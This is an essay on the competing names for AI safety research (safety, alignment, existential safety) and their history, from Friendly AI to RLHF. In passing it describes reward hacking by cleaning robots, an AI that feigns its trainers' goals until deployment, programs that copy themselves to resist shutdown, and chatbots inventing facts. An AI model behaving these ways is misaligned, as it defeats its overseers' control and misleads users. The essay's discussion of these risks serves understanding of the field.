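# Naming the field of AI safety: the competing terms and how they affect communication with academics

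## What the field is called and why the name is disputed

AI safety, AI alignment, AGI safety and AI existential safety are overlapping names for research and policy work that aims to prevent disasters from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The people who do this work include university researchers, engineers at AI companies and staff of government institutes. They disagree about which name is accurate, and many of them switch between names without remarking on it. AISafety.info, in *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control*, defines the terms for newcomers and warns that the distinctions between them are vague. Much of the argument has taken place on two discussion websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.)

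An October 2022 exchange on LessWrong covers most of the dispute. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, reported in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) that academics often took "AI safety" to mean fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. He meant the much narrower problem of keeping very capable AI systems under control and working towards the right goals. He blamed the field for the confusion because, in his view, it had failed until fairly recently to explain its core ideas to academics.

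A commenter, harfe, partly blamed the name "AI safety" for the misunderstandings, which harfe found understandable, and wrote that "AGI safety" or "AGI alignment" would be a more honest description. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Hobbhahn had found it easier not to raise existential risk unless people asked. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. harfe replied that some of the misunderstandings will probably persist if people present AI safety without mentioning existential risk.

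Hobbhahn replied that the choice between "AGI safety", "AI safety" and "ML safety" (ML is machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data) seemed to him to matter less than the arguments that follow. He advised against starting with existential risk, but said many of his conversations reached it after half an hour. This advice is milder than the sentence harfe had objected to, so harfe had not misread him.

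### The questions inside the exchange

Whether a name is accurate depends on what the field does. Whether academics understand it depends on what they already associate with the words, which somebody could find out by asking them. Speakers have to decide whether and when to mention existential risk whichever name they use. For example, a speaker could introduce the work as "AGI safety" and never mention extinction, or call it "AI safety" and mention extinction in the first minute.

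harfe joined these questions because a more specific name and a plain mention of extinction would both correct the same mistake. Hobbhahn's answer deals with what academics understand and with what to tell them, and it leaves accuracy alone. A name can have little effect on a conversation and still describe the field badly. harfe could therefore be right about honesty while Hobbhahn is right about effect.

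Neither Hobbhahn nor harfe had much evidence about the name's effect. Hobbhahn called his view an impression, and he reported no comparison in which similar audiences heard different names. harfe cited no data. Hobbhahn did report that the confusion usually took little time to clear up, which supports his view for conversations, but less so for course titles or calls for papers, where nobody is there to explain the name. Another commenter, Karl von Wendt, took the same post as support for changing the vocabulary. He wanted people to talk about "uncontrollable AI" instead of "misaligned AGI".

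### Basic definitions

In the broad sense, AI safety is work to prevent or reduce any harm from AI, including harm from a self-driving car that fails to brake for a pedestrian. The UK government adopted a version of this definition in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It covers deliberate and accidental harms, whether physical, psychological, social or economic, to anyone from a single person to the whole world. The government acknowledged disagreement about several key terms and offered its definitions as working ones. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad sense on principle. They argue that work on bias, misinformation and privacy is continuous with the work that people have historically treated as central to AI safety, and that every effort to prevent harm from AI should be judged on its merits.

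In the narrow sense, AI safety is work to prevent catastrophes on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. A small example of lost control would be an office program that keeps running, and copies itself to other computers, after staff have tried to shut it down. The narrow sense concerns systems so capable that nobody could stop them. *What is AI safety?*, on AISafety.info, reports that people mostly use the term in the context of existential risk and only sometimes more broadly. That is probably true of the site's writers and readers, but *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that other communities use "AI safety" for the safety of self-driving cars and unmanned aircraft.

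By these definitions, the academics in Hobbhahn's conversations used the term correctly and only guessed wrong about which sense he intended. Hobbhahn granted that fairness, self-driving cars and medical AI belong to a "very wide definition" of AI safety, and a year later the British government adopted an equally wide definition. The government's institute planned to test AI systems for biased outputs and for the ability to deceive their operators and replicate themselves, so its plans covered both senses of the term.

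A translation app does one job, whereas an AGI could translate a contract, check it against the law and then prepare the company's accounts, all at least as well as the people who do those things for a living. Beyond that, definitions differ considerably. The interviewer in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews published by the research organisation FAR.AI, asked instead about "human-level AI", defined as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Don't call it AI alignment* uses a looser definition of AGI that already includes ChatGPT, though it doesn't count ChatGPT as human-level AGI. AGI safety is work on preventing harm from AGI in particular, by any method.

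AI alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its designers, its users or humanity want it to pursue, though people who use the term differ over whose goals count. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, gives the example of GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 could translate the names of fruit into French if a user typed a list of English words with their French equivalents and left the last one blank. But users could not get a translation simply by asking, because GPT-3 did not follow instructions. Its developers had trained it only to predict the next word of text from the internet.

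Krueger uses "alignment" strictly for what an AI is trying to do, and distinguishes misalignment from failures that happen because the AI does not know how to do something. One participant in the discussion of *Don't call it AI alignment* used the term more broadly, citing an AI picture of a hand with the wrong number of fingers as an example of misalignment. On Krueger's account that example is doubtful, since the image generator may simply be bad at drawing hands.

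Intent alignment, a more modest aim, means that the AI tries to do what its operator intends, whether or not that is good. A translation app that faithfully translates a swindler's letter is aligned in this sense. Alignment in any of these senses is only one way to prevent harm. In its textbook, CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, distinguishes alignment from control, which means monitoring an AI system, confining it or shutting it off if it acts against human interests.

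AI existential safety is work to reduce existential risk from AI by any means, technical or political. Survivors can rebuild after an earthquake, but humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe, because extinction would leave no survivors and a permanent loss of control would leave people no means of regaining what they lost. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a book chapter on the history of this work, defines existential risks as those at least comparable to human extinction in their moral significance. An outcome that left people alive could therefore qualify if it were bad enough.

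AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability, transparency and other social effects of AI, mostly of systems in use. A hiring program that ranks women below equally qualified men is a typical case. Here too, the vocabulary overlaps between fields. CeSIA's explanation of the purpose of AI ethics refers to AI developments being "aligned" with human dignity and fairness, but Krueger uses the word in a different sense.

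### Four standards for a name

A name should cover the intended work and no more, so whether it fits depends on which work that is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think a name that includes bias and privacy has the right breadth, but harfe, who wanted a name for the work Hobbhahn was presenting, considered it too broad. For work on preventing catastrophes, "AI safety" is too broad, and "alignment", taken strictly, is too narrow because it leaves out off switches and monitoring. Nate Soares, who works on alignment, argued in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* (October 2022) that "safety" is also too narrow, because making an AGI safe is one part of the problem and people who hear the term may think a safe but useless AGI would count as success.

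The name should also let an outsider guess roughly what the field is about without an explanation. In a LessWrong discussion, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, a teacher who covers the subject in an economics course at Smith College preferred "AI safety" because people new to the issues find it far clearer. This is one teacher's judgement, though a plausible one, since students know what "safety" means. However, the academics in Tübingen also knew what the word means and still thought the name referred to a different subject.

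The word "safe" can mislead in a more serious way. A participant in the discussion of *Don't call it AI alignment* imagined an AGI that was certain never to conquer humanity but killed thousands of people every year. A researcher thinking only of extinction might call it safe. The participant said anyone else who heard that claim would rightly feel misled and angry.

The field's name should be one that academics respect enough to put in the title of a paper or on a grant application. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment, and the researchers who worked on existential risk from AI, as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares the feeling to the suspicion people have of someone who wants to recruit them to a religion. Both are describing attitudes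 to a community and its ideas, so a new name might change those attitudes only a little. Vocabulary can still cause problems of its own. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post complained of LessWrong terms that reuse the name of an existing academic concept for a new idea, which confuses researchers who already know the old one.

Finally, the meaning should stay the same over time, so that a word means the same thing in a 2018 paper as in a 2026 job advertisement. So far, meanings have shifted. Soares remarked in 2022 that "alignment" was already sliding on "the semantic treadmill" and that he might soon need a replacement. In *Alignment and safety part one*, Krueger recalls a researcher who told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. Governments change their terms too. The UK's AI Safety Institute became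 the AI Security Institute in February 2025, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025).

A name that does well by one of these standards can do badly by another. Krueger gives an example from that institute, where he and Yarin Gal were the first two research directors. Gal accepted the label "AI safety" for his own work but did not go by "AI existential safety". People in the field had promoted the longer name because "AI safety" had come to cover too much, and it is the more exact term for work against extinction. Krueger does not report Gal's reasons. Gal may have disliked the association with extinction, in which case the more exact name made the field somewhat less respectable. Or he may have worked on other problems, in which case the name correctly excluded his work. Either way, the two directors could share the label "AI safety" because it did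 not specify which harms either of them worked on.

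## "AI safety": a broad name that helped the field gain acceptance

"Friendly AI" was an early name for work on the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, used it for an AI that was generally benevolent and, on the whole, benefited humanity. According to *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, his institute at first hoped to build such an AI. The AI's main goal would be to become friendlier, and it would correct its idea of friendliness as it gained experience. Yudkowsky later proposed that the AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, as far as their wishes agreed.

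The name "Friendly AI" described a machine that nobody knew how to build. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute after it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), granted in an interview on its website that Friendly AI might be impossible. The name also didn't suit more ordinary work. An engineer trying to make speech recognition work for people with unfamiliar accents would probably not have called this research on Friendly AI.

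### Yampolskiy's "AI safety engineering"

Muehlhauser was interviewing Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who had proposed a different approach under a different name. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, Yampolskiy argued against letting machines make ethical decisions and called for a "new science of safety engineering". He told Muehlhauser that developers should treat an AI system like a manufactured product and check whether it strictly meets its specification. His example was a military drone, which has to judge which people deserve to die if it chooses whom to shoot, but not if it only finds possible targets and leaves the decision to a human.

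Yampolskiy was very pessimistic, even though this sounds like ordinary engineering. He thought fully autonomous machines could never be safe, and that safety engineering would at best delay problems. In his paper, he had challenged scientists to build systems that could prove their own safety even while improving themselves, but in the interview he doubted that anyone could produce such a proof.

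The terms "safety engineering" and "Friendly AI" did not belong to rival groups. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox asked for systems with "human-friendly values", and Joshua Fox belonged to the Singularity Institute. Closer To Truth's short biography *Roman Yampolskiy* says he is widely credited with coining "AI safety" in 2011, but it gives no source. His papers support a claim to the longer phrase, but several people could easily have combined two words as common as "AI" and "safety" independently.

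### The open letter of January 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that worked to reduce existential risks, invited about 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics to a private conference in Puerto Rico. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn paid for it, as Ó hÉigeartaigh reported in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The institute's open letter from the meeting, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial".

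The letter's wording is very mild. Its signatories wanted to reap the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls", and their demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter mentions the end of disease and poverty as a possible benefit, but it names no specific harm and never uses the words "safety", "risk" or "superintelligence". It does use "robust", which was already a technical term in machine learning. So a researcher who thought talk of human extinction was nonsense could sign the letter without conceding anything.

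Many eminent researchers signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. So did Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. *AI Magazine* printed the text in December as Russell, Dietterich and colleagues' *Letter to the Editor* (2015), under the names of the first ten signatories on the list. Those ten were AI professors, founders of AI companies and a research director at Microsoft.

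People around the letter used "AI safety" freely. In *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge announced that "AI scientists and AI safety researchers" had signed, and counted Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser among the safety researchers. A few days later, Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, he explained that he had signed because "AI safety is important". The conference was titled "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", but by October its organisers had headed the Future of Life Institute's web page about it *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

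So in January 2015 an "AI safety researcher" could still mean, at least to CSER, someone who worried about superintelligence. The letter did not use the term, so its signatures are good evidence that mild wording appealed to AI researchers but poor evidence that the name "AI safety" did. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 A Year in Review* claims that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about AI safety before the conference, and that nearly everyone there had signed by the end. Signing committed them to little, however, and they could continue their work as before.

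### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Seventeen months later, a group from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley used the name in the title of a technical paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper covered accidents, which it defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that results when people design an AI system badly and put it to use. It noted that public discussion often used "AI safety" to mean the effort to reduce this risk.

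The paper's main example is a robot that cleans offices. If its designers reward it only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase that stands in the way, because nothing in its goal gives the vase any value. The paper's term for this is a negative side effect. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its camera, which is reward hacking. In both cases the designers have written the wrong objective function, the formula that scores how well a system is doing.

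A robot can also go wrong when its designers know what they want. It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object, so it has to guess from a few answers. This problem is called scalable oversight. While learning, the robot might experiment by pushing a wet mop into an electrical socket, which would be a failure of safe exploration. If it was trained on a factory floor, it may use methods that are dangerous in an office. Machine learning researchers call such a change in surroundings distributional shift.

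Amodei and colleagues wrote in their introduction that public discussion had dwelt on superintelligence, but that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". Doing so, they added, could lead to imprecise speculation. They placed MIRI and Bostrom's institute in a "futurist community" and described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own. They still thought larger accidents were worth preparing for, though harder to gauge, and they expected the same basic problems to matter more as AI improved.

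Machine learning researchers could read all this as a list of problems in their own field, since accidents can happen without a malicious machine and they routinely write objective functions. The group also began by calling AI "overwhelmingly beneficial for humanity". In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), the post announcing the paper, Olah promised to ground the concerns in "real machine learning research".

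"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" widened the term to cover accidents of any severity, from a broken vase to a catastrophe, but Amodei and colleagues listed fairness, privacy, security and deliberate misuse as related problems outside their subject. By contrast, the definition that the British government adopted in 2023 includes deliberate harm. Even the paper's boundary was hard to keep. Amodei's favourite example of distributional shift was the Google photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas after its developers had trained it mostly on pictures of white people. Most AI ethics researchers would regard that as a problem in their own field.

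The reception was "extremely positive", Amodei said in an interview that August, which Ariel Conn published as *Transcript* (2016). Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI and a vocal critic of worries about long-term risk, had told a journalist that these were "the right people asking the right questions". But Amodei was judging the success of his own paper, and Etzioni had also signed the open letter, so he was easier to persuade than some other critics. Amodei's explanation for the reception is more useful. He thought people like Etzioni had doubts because it was unclear how anyone could work on the problem, and the paper offered problems that researchers could write papers about. If he is right, the research tasks helped more than the vocabulary did. A paper with the same title about superintelligent agents would probably have been received less well.

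### Was the broad name a strategy?

In *Alignment and safety part one* (2026), Krueger writes that people adopted "AI safety" around 2015 in what he views as an effort to "legitimize" work on existential risk by broadening it to include things like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. He cites *Concrete Problems* as an example. He thinks the effort partly succeeded but also diluted the term. As evidence for both, he says that Yarin Gal, his fellow research director at the UK institute, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher.

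Krueger was close to these events, and Amodei and colleagues thanked him for detailed feedback on their paper. But he presents his account of the motive as his own view and quotes nobody who had that motive.

Amodei's statements from the time support part of the account. In Wiblin's *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), he recalled being unhappy with the existing AI safety community's phrasing. He said machine learning researchers largely thought AI safety was about machines that would malevolently attack their creators, or worried that talking about it would feed such fears. He wanted research that could point towards AGI without making "every other word we say" AGI. So Amodei had AGI in mind, and he chose his words for an audience that was wary of it.

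Amodei's main reason was that nobody could experiment on an AGI, because nobody could build one. He therefore looked for problems with a small version that researchers could test now and a large version that might matter later. He told Conn's listeners that he had learned from speech recognition how a system can do very well on one accent and terribly on another. He also told them that his difference with people who worried about extreme scenarios was "tactical". *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a summary of a discussion with him, reports his view that safety research should be worth doing even for someone who does not think about long-term safety.

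People seldom say that they chose a word to seem respectable, so the absence of such a statement is weak evidence that they didn't. Still, Amodei was frank about his audience, and his interest in everyday failures seems to have been genuine, so it is misleading to treat the paper's cleaning robot example as a disguise for work on extinction. Krueger's account fits the organisers of the open letter better, because their institute existed to reduce existential risk but their letter does not mention it. However, they said their goal was to find research directions that would increase the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls, and they did not explain why they left out extinction.

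Krueger's date also needs some care, because people already used "AI safety" for the study of superintelligence by the time of the letter. In 2015 and 2016, more people began to use the name, and it came to cover more topics.

He is right that the wider meaning had a drawback, which soon appeared. Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that some of his colleagues at OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory working towards AGI, said his safety research was machine learning work and they could not see how it connected to AGI. Later writers have read *Concrete Problems* in opposite ways. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) defines AI safety as a field concerned with long-term risks from AGI and names *Concrete Problems* as its landmark paper. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) looks for real cases of three of the same problems to find out what the original definitions miss.

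The dilution did not last in every setting. Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI safety" had until recently been the most common term for technical work on existential risk, but that "AI alignment" had overtaken it. He now thinks "AI safety" is again shorthand for existential safety, while also covering a larger set of concerns. This breadth also created a political problem. Early safety work on language models dealt prominently with racial and gender bias, which Krueger believes made it easier for the Trump administration and technology companies to dismiss AI safety as "wokeness". Some organisations have since changed "safety" to "security".

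Whether the broad name was accurate depends on how much the small failures have in common with the large ones. Amodei thought they had a lot in common. He saw photo software processing faces unlike those in its training data and an AGI moving from a simulation into the real world as small and large versions of the same problem. He admitted that very powerful systems would almost certainly have problems of their own, but he was less confident that anyone could identify them in advance. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* describes one possible example, a system that pretends to share its trainers' goal until they deploy it, which is hard to imagine the cleaning robot doing. The more of the danger comes from cases like this, the less informative a shared name is about the work.

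### "Short-term" and "long-term" safety

For some years people tried to divide the broad field into short-term and long-term problems. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark did so in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the longer document behind the open letter. The short-term part includes unemployment, legal liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and methods for checking that software does what it should. The long-term part is about systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

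This sorts research by how capable the AI is and then labels it with a time frame. Russell and colleagues argued that if very capable AI had a non-negligible chance of arriving in the foreseeable future, some research was worth funding now, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They did not claim that such AI was far away, but calling a problem long-term makes it sound like one that can wait. Conn had watched the White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016, where researchers insisted that nobody needed to address long-term concerns yet. She also recalled Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, comparing such concerns to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

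Krueger likewise objects that the labels implied existential risk was far off. He never thought that was right, and he finds it less plausible now that AI that could pose such a risk may be only a few years away. He also objects that "short-term safety" grouped research on fairness and transparency with research on preventing car crashes, although hardly anyone did both.

The labels "short-term" and "long-term" did not even separate the two kinds of safety research consistently. The short-term part of the document by Russell and colleagues includes a robot vacuum cleaner that earns its reward by dumping out dirt and sucking it up again. This is an example of reward hacking, one of five problems in a paper that Olah co-wrote. In June 2016 Olah called the five problems "long-term research questions", but two months later his co-author Amodei agreed that the paper focused on "shorter term issues".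 Both were right, because Olah meant that the problems would become serious later and Amodei meant that researchers could study them in existing systems.

Amodei disliked the contrast because it suggested that time spent on one kind of safety was taken from the other. He preferred to follow a single problem from weak systems to strong ones. Even people who doubt that this works could have avoided the confusion by describing the size of the harm, using phrases such as "could kill a pedestrian" and "could kill everyone", which contain no forecast.

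### Counting the field

The name "AI safety" is so broad that the field can look large or tiny, depending on who is counted. By 11 January 2015, over 70 researchers had signed the open letter endorsing research on beneficial AI, according to CSER, and the total later passed 8,000. Most of these signatories may never have done any such research.

Counting papers has similar difficulties. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* counts 170 papers in the literature that Amodei and colleagues surveyed in 2016. That number appears to cover their whole reference list, including work on the game of Go and on medicine that they cited only as signs of progress or promise. Their paragraph on the "futurist community", the people most concerned with superintelligence, cites 11 works.

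At OpenAI in July 2017, the number of safety people depended heavily on the rule for counting them. OpenAI had about 55 staff when Amodei spoke to Wiblin. The safety team was Amodei and Paul Christiano, and a third person was due to start within weeks. Amodei said three or four people were doing technical work on these problems. But he said most of the staff were worried about the issues or thought them worth considering, which would mean at least 28 people.

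## "AI alignment": a technical term whose meaning spread

Shortly before the open letter of January 2015, MIRI began to replace "Friendly AI" with "aligned AI". Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalls that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, suggested "alignment" to the institute in 2014. Bensinger says the term changed in MIRI's drafts between 23 October and 20 November of that year.

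Russell wrote about a "value alignment problem" in an essay that November. He was worried about the utility function, the formula an AI system uses to rank outcomes. People's values are hard to define, so the formula may leave out something they care about. Russell wrote that when the formula depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values. For example, if designers score a building's heating software only on temperature and fuel cost, it might keep every window shut all winter, because stale air doesn't lower its score. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

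Shapiro and Shachter had written about "value alignment" in 2002, before Russell's essay, but few people cited their paper, and it may not have influenced him. A participant in the LessWrong thread about whether people prefer "AI alignment" or "AI safety" thought Bensinger had picked up the word from Russell's essay. Bensinger, who is better placed to know, remembers someone suggesting it to MIRI directly.

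One LessWrong reader of Russell's essay thought such a name could attract outsiders. The reader gave the example of a company whose trading software rewrites itself, which would want proof that the software would still pursue profit afterwards. The reader thought this company would be more interested in an institute that studied how to preserve an AI's goals than in one concerned with the friendliness of AI, even if both did the same research.

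MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (December 2014) defines a smarter-than-human system as aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". MIRI saw three challenges: making an agent pursue the goals researchers gave it, specifying goals that were beneficial, and ensuring that the agent would help its programmers correct their mistakes. The term therefore covered both choosing a good goal and getting an AI to pursue it.

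### Why MIRI dropped "value"

MIRI's definition mentions human interests and beneficial goals but not values. MIRI did keep using Russell's longer phrase, "value alignment", for a while, and in July 2016 it was planning a second research agenda called "Value Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems". It probably came to prefer the shorter term because "value alignment" suggests an AI that has learned everything people care about. An AI with one limited task, such as designing a machine part, wouldn't need to know all that, but its designers would still have to make sure it did the task without causing a disaster.

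Bensinger's later advice fits this explanation. In 2017, he suggested that Paul Christiano, who had been calling his research "AI control", use "alignment" as a synonym for what Bostrom called the control problem. Bostrom meant the problem of how someone who builds an AI to act for them can make sure that it does. A shop owner similarly has to make sure that a hired manager runs the shop properly, but the manager doesn't need to share all of the owner's moral views to do that.

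"Value" also misled people outside the field. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell explains that economists and AI researchers use the word for how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". In ordinary speech, values are what people use to resolve moral dilemmas. Someone thinking of the ordinary meaning may ask what gives scientists like Russell the right to decide a machine's values. He therefore recommends talking about human preferences instead.

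### The case for the name

In April 2018, Christiano defined the term narrowly as intent alignment, meaning that an AI is trying to do what its operator wants. Suppose an AI buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano would call the AI aligned because it was trying to please the operator. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

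Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked this definition because it isolates the problem he considered urgent. An AI that is trying to do what people want can still make mistakes, but he thought it much less likely to cause human extinction. The term "AI safety" does not separate this problem from others. A self-driving car that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow has a safety problem, but it may still be aligned in Christiano's sense.

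Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these discussions, objected that Christiano's definition moves important problems out of alignment and into competence. For example, a well-meaning AI might corrupt people's values by giving them persuasive but wrong moral arguments. Under Christiano's definition, this could be an honest mistake rather than misalignment, but Dai considered this problem crucial and urgent. He also pointed out that if Christiano called alignment the most urgent problem, listeners who used MIRI's broader definition would misunderstand him.

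Christiano conceded that a definition shouldn't decide by implication which research matters most. He still wanted separate words for separate problems so that people could compare them. This is a good reason to have a term for what he meant, but not a reason to choose "alignment", which MIRI had already used for something wider. Christiano himself had no strong view on whether the term should be "alignment".

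### What the name leaves out

Outsiders may not know what "alignment" means in AI, or may guess wrong. The person who started the LessWrong thread had heard that "AI alignment" was the preferred term, but only from members of LessWrong's own community who worked on existential risk. A participant replied that OpenAI, DeepMind and a group at Berkeley also used it, but traced practically all current usage back to MIRI at least in part. The term was therefore fairly well established among specialists, but people who haven't read their work may not recognize it. In an office, the word can just mean agreement. A reader of the linguistics blog Language Log recalled raising a concern with a manager at a technology company, who replied, "I am totally aligned with you".

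Christiano noted that when he replaced "AI control" with "alignment", he also excluded containment methods, such as locking an AI in a very secure box. His definition also excludes governance, meaning the laws and institutions that decide who may build an AI and what they may do with it.

The term "alignment" also doesn't specify whom an AI is aligned with. In 2014, one reader of Russell's essay objected that people's values diverge, so no AI could be aligned with two people who disagree. Another replied that an AI could still serve a combination of their values reasonably well unless the conflict was severe. The Effective Altruism Forum post that proposed dropping "alignment" made a similar objection. It concluded from an informal Twitter poll that even many utilitarians, who think the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, would not want an AI aligned only with utilitarianism.

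### Aimability and goalcraft

*“AI Alignment” is a Dangerously Overloaded Term*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes replacing “AI alignment” with two terms. Aimability, which is close to intent alignment, means getting an AI to do what its developer, owner or user intends. Goalcraft means working out which goals for AI would lead to the best outcomes. For example, getting a missile to always hit its target is a problem of aimability, while choosing the target is a problem of goalcraft.

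The post's author ran informal Twitter polls on what "alignment" means and found people split roughly evenly between these two definitions. The polls are still decent evidence of confusion, because the author's followers probably knew the subject better than most people and so should have been more likely to agree on the word. The author compares "alignment" to an imaginary field of "Gud Car Studies", which would combine engine design with deciding where to drive.

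According to the post, almost all technical work on alignment is about aimability. The author argues that because goalcraft has no common name of its own, researchers drift towards aimability, where they can improve a measurement and publish a paper. But by the post's own account, aimability offers measurable results, which would attract researchers whatever the field was called. The author also blames an early decision by Yudkowsky to discourage discussion of what the world should look like after superintelligence. Yudkowsky expected such discussion to waste time on political arguments.

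The two parts may be harder to separate than the new terms imply. Christiano thought that clarifying the phrase "what the operator wants" was itself part of the alignment problem. A user who asks an AI to make a city healthier has given it a goal but left part of that goal undefined. The AI cannot begin without some idea of what health is and how much freedom people should give up for it.

### How language models changed the word

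By the time most machine learning researchers took up the term "alignment", people concerned with existential risk had been organising under that name for several years. Shah started a newsletter with the word in its name in April 2018, and the Alignment Forum, a website for research discussions, opened that July. Brian Christian published the book *The Alignment Problem* in October 2020.

Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* uses GPT-3 to explain the next change. The model was able to translate the names of fruit but didn't do so when asked. Before GPT-3, many AI researchers thought it silly to talk about an AI's intentions. Afterwards they had a practical reason to do so, because a company that wanted to sell such a model had to get it to use its abilities on request.

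Developers did so largely with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. Krueger writes that alignment techniques turned the model into a product that anyone could use without special tricks, and that problems AI researchers had dismissed as nonsense became central "almost overnight". He is writing from personal experience and gives no count of papers or researchers.

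The meaning of "alignment" broadened when researchers began using it for getting language models to do what people want, without Krueger's distinction between what an AI is trying to do and what it knows how to do. A chatbot that gets a sum wrong because it can't do arithmetic is misaligned only in the newer sense.

Some people in the older community thought that making GPT follow instructions wasn't alignment. One LessWrong commenter expected wide agreement that it was capability research, except from people who worked at places like OpenAI and DeepMind. Christiano replied that teaching a model to understand instructions improves its capability, but training it to follow instructions it already understands is alignment. This distinction can be hard to apply, because a single round of training could do both, and its developers might not know how much of each they had done.

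### Christiano on who blurred the meaning

The same commenter had complained that companies were using "alignment" for things unrelated to its goal of keeping AI from killing everyone. Christiano denied that the word had ever meant this. Russell used it to mean agreement with human values and MIRI used it to mean the pursuit of beneficial goals, both broader than not killing everyone. Christiano described the problem as "a community being bad at defining and using terms" and rejected the story that outsiders had corrupted a word with a clear meaning.

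Christiano was especially critical of Yudkowsky's definition, which covered all research relevant to building advanced AI that has good results in the real world. Under that definition, people have to settle what would lead to good results before they can agree on what counts as alignment research. Christiano thought people should define the problem they want to work on and then argue separately that it matters.

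The early definitions support Christiano. Krueger remembers the history somewhat differently. In *Alignment and safety part one*, he recalls people adopting "alignment" specifically for the problem of stopping a superintelligent AI from going rogue and killing everyone. The commenter eventually took a position between the two, concluding that the word had never referred only to existential risk but that discussions of it on LessWrong had usually been only about that risk. This is probably right. MIRI's 2014 definition applied only to systems smarter than humans, so a reader could easily learn the word from discussions of extinction without noticing that the definition was broader.

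Christiano said he had tried to use the term consistently since 2017, but his definitions have varied too. *AI alignment topics*, his undated note about research funding, defines alignment as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". An AI that faithfully helps a swindler would meet the 2018 definition but not this one.

Christiano also worried about the word's association with chatbots. Soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, he described existing AI systems as misaligned because they often did things their designers didn't want, such as inventing facts and insisting on them. He thought researchers could usefully test alignment methods on these systems. But he feared that companies would use the methods to make extremely cautious and inoffensive chatbots, and that people annoyed by these chatbots would turn against alignment itself. He wanted the public to distinguish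 the technical problem from company policy. Alignment would let each developer decide whether its chatbot writes sexual content, and their decisions could differ.

In *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, Casper accepted the worry about a backlash but opposed treating the two as separate. One reader of Christiano's post defended some of the backlash. The reader argued that if alignment means that an AI does what its designer wants, it could concentrate power in the hands of developers or governments, so critics may have reason to oppose the research as well as the policies. Christiano replied that any method that could make AI serve humanity's overall values could also make it serve a smaller group. If so, redefining alignment would not remove the danger.

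### Krueger's five confusions

In part two of his essay, Krueger lists five confusions about "alignment" and claims that all of them make the situation seem better than it is. He is right about statements that report success, such as "our AI is aligned". But when someone reports a failure, most of these confusions can make the situation seem worse than it is. AI companies have more reason to advertise successes than failures, so in their announcements the confusions probably make the situation seem better more often than worse.

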